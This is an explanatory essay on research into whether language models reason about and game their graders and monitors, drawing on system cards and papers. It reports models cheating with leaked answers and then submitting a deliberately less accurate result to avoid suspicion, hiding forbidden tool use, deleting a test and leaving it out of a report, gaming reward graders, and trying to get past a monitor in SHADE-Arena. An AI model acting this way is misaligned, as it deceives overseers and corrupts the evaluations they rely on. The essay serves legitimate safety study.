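Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall in the records test means that o3 had learned to be honest for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

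In ordinary use, researchers found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The two rates aren't comparable because they involve different models and units. Both count only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so they omit any metagaming that the monitor missed or the model didn't write down.

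### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model may write about a grader without acting on what it writes, or act on beliefs it never writes down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed models' beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour.

They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while another authority, such as the developer, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. If f is the use of comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the developer, then:

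grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

For example, if the two copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The setup gives the developer the opposing preference because otherwise a model that learned of the grader's preference might infer that everyone liked comprehensions.

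The gap tended to grow over o3's capability training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed closer to zero. In two tests, the honesty of a late version of o3 also varied quite a lot depending on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. An early version showed only a small difference. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

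The outputs changed with the grader, so a fixed style can't explain this. But the researchers gave the models fictional information about the grader, so the experiment doesn't show whether the beliefs models form on their own are accurate. In one example, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number and shown a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. A model that defers this readily to its idea of a grader will do badly whenever that idea is wrong.

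### The less suspicious submission

The clearest case of a model choosing between outputs by how suspicious they would look is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model in April. To check whether the model had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 transcripts for signs of it. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts, or parts of them, that scored above a low threshold, and found one with genuine sandbagging-related behaviour.

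The task in that transcript was to train a small model on some data and submit predictions for more data. Mythos Preview got hold of the correct answers and the scoring code, which it was not meant to have, and used them to make unfairly accurate predictions. It then compared three possible submissions with mean squared errors (the average squared difference between a prediction and the correct value) of about 0, 0.89 and 3.71. The model reasoned that an error near 0 might look like cheating if a person reviewed it. After wavering, it submitted the version with an error of 0.89.

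The actual grader was a program that returned a pass or a fail. The model expected the less accurate versions to pass comfortably, so it could make its submission look less suspicious and still expect to pass. The human reviewer was hypothetical, and Anthropic does not report showing the three submissions to anyone to see which would arouse suspicion. A researcher who could see the model's reasoning did discover the cheating, but that doesn't show whether the predictions alone would have revealed it.

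This is close in form to a detection forecast, since the model ranked its own outputs by how likely a reviewer was to object. But it needed only one rule, that perfect results look suspicious, and most people could come up with that rule without knowing anything about the reviewer. The model also had only three candidates to rank, which differed mainly in accuracy. Ranking a hundred different errors by how visible they are would be much harder.

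Anthropic gives two mitigating explanations. The model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to hide its abilities, so this isn't a typical case of sandbagging. The scoring code also contained a comment describing this kind of exploit as interesting to observe, and the model treated this comment as possible permission. Anthropic still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier models, though those models may just have found fewer opportunities to cheat.

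In four of the other transcripts the researcher reviewed, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat and rejected it on ethical grounds, sometimes accepting a score of zero. The count of one suspicious case also depends on Sonnet 4.6's screening, because no person read the roughly 980 transcripts it did not flag.

### Guesses about an unnamed grader

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, includes cases where the model brought up a grader that its prompt had not mentioned. These occurred early in training, while the model was operating ordinary computer programs.

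In one case, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, and it listed four things that the grader would probably check. The user had either asked for each of these or asked for something that directly implied it, so asking what the grader would check was nearly the same as asking what the user wanted. In another case, the model had two correct ways to set up a query and picked the more readable one with the grader in mind.

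In a third, less innocent case, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking about the date, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set earlier and considered how to satisfy the grader. Anthropic doesn't report whether the guess was right. It considers the cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. But it saw no clear instances of this in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

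The most specific guess about what a grader will notice comes from Anthropic's search for sandbagging in Opus 4.8. On a task with two conflicting requirements, a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests prioritized the one that was easier to check. It reasoned that the grader would definitely mark a failure on that requirement as wrong, but probably couldn't verify the other.

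The model compared two possible flaws in its own work by how likely a particular grader was to catch each one, which is the comparison needed to forecast detection. Anthropic classed the transcript as an ordinary weighing of trade-offs, which is fair because the task could not be done perfectly under a strict reading of its instructions. Anthropic does not report whether the grader could verify the second requirement. Anyone with access to the scoring code could check this guess and many others like it.

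### Grader awareness in the activations

These cases were discovered because the model wrote down its reasoning. To look for unwritten reasoning, Anthropic trained an activation verbaliser, a model that turns another model's activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, but trusts an idea more when it recurs across many parts of a text.

The Mythos Preview card describes two examples from training:

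- The model had instructions to avoid certain tools. It used one anyway and labelled its work as though it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to a trick and to signalling compliance to possible checkers, although the model had written nothing about a grader.
- The model had to repair some code without modifying the tests. Its repair broke another test, so it deleted that test and left this out of its report. The descriptions referred to a worry about being penalised for the deletion.

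The grader was presumably automated in the first example. In the second, the prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so it was natural for the model to expect grading. The model had also argued that the deleted file was redundant and that removing a file was different from modifying it. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness affected either output, or report whether either grader was fooled. In the deletion case, the activations suggest a fear of detection rather than an estimate of how likely it was.

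Anthropic measured how common this was in Opus 4.8. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, took activations from 50 random points in each, and had a Claude model judge whether descriptions of those activations reflected reasoning about a grader. About 5% of episodes contained such reasoning when neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

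Claude models did much of the judging, which is one reason for caution. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, separates "nominal" awareness, where the model only registers that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Anthropic again used 50 points per episode, then had a second Claude classifier decide which kind of awareness was present, based on the surrounding text and a summary of the task.

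As a check, Anthropic built probes from pairs of short prompts describing an assistant writing code, some of which said the code was for a grade. In tasks where awareness was common, the probes gave higher readings on episodes the classifiers had labelled grader-aware. This partly answers the objection about shared assumptions, because the probes don't depend on a Claude model's judgement.

Awareness was concentrated in coding tasks where Anthropic thought the model had the most opportunity to exploit a language-model grader. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in these high-risk tasks. The card gives the rates in charts, and Digital Applied (2026) puts them at about 24% of episodes in these tasks, with 6% exploitative. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which covered all kinds of training. Both kinds of awareness rose during training in the high-risk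 tasks, and nominal awareness rose more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

Anthropic then suppressed the activations associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions, but the substance of its code stayed largely the same. Its reward also fell, most sharply when Anthropic suppressed the direction associated with exploiting a language-model judge through style.

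Of the evidence in the three cards, this comes closest to comparing a model's information about its grader with the grader's verdicts. The information seems to have been accurate enough to raise scores on average. But it raised them through general habits of presentation that a model can apply to every answer, which fits the style account.

When Anthropic rewrote some of the prompts to look more like real use, these habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside the company. Anthropic doesn't think grader awareness seriously harmed the model's alignment, though all these measurements come from a different version of the model than the one it released.

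*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card for those later models, reports that Anthropic still found the model sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it.

### Guesses and verdicts

Models can guess with some accuracy whether they are being tested. At the end of each transcript, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to rate from 0 to 1 how likely the conversation was to be a synthetic evaluation. The ratings were markedly higher for tests than for real coding sessions, even when Anthropic had built the tests from real sessions. Researchers compared these forecasts with the truth, but the forecasts were about whether the model was being tested, not what a human or automated grader would notice.

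SHADE-Arena provides evidence about real verdicts. In this test, Anthropic tells a model to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. In the results published with Opus 4.8, the older Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the side task in roughly 90% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and almost never completed it undetected. It mentioned the side task in its reasoning in about 99% of runs, even though Anthropic had told it that the monitor would see the reasoning.

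The monitor was also based on Opus 4.6, but this similarity did not help the model much. The result is weak evidence about forecasting, because Anthropic had instructed the model to try, so the attempt doesn't show that the model expected to succeed. But the result does show that a model can have information about a monitor and fail to use it.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models tried to exploit flawed scoring during training in 20% to 28% of cases, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end, but that Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for it only 0.06% of the time. That is about one attempt in 300 if the 0.06% covers all episodes, and fewer if it covers only attempts.

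This low success rate could mean that the model greatly overestimates what it can get past a grader. Mowshowitz prefers the explanation that Anthropic improved its graders faster than the model improved at exploiting them. A model that forecasts perfectly could also have a low success rate, because if failure carries no penalty, it has a reason to try even when it correctly puts its chances at one in 300. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the chances the model assigned to each attempt.

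Developers could collect such a record much faster for these graders than for human reviewers, because a program can return thousands of verdicts in the time a clinician takes to check one answer. But a model that forecasts a program's verdicts well might not forecast people's verdicts well. A program follows fixed rules that a capable model can often guess, whereas models are still poor at judging even which exam questions people find hard.
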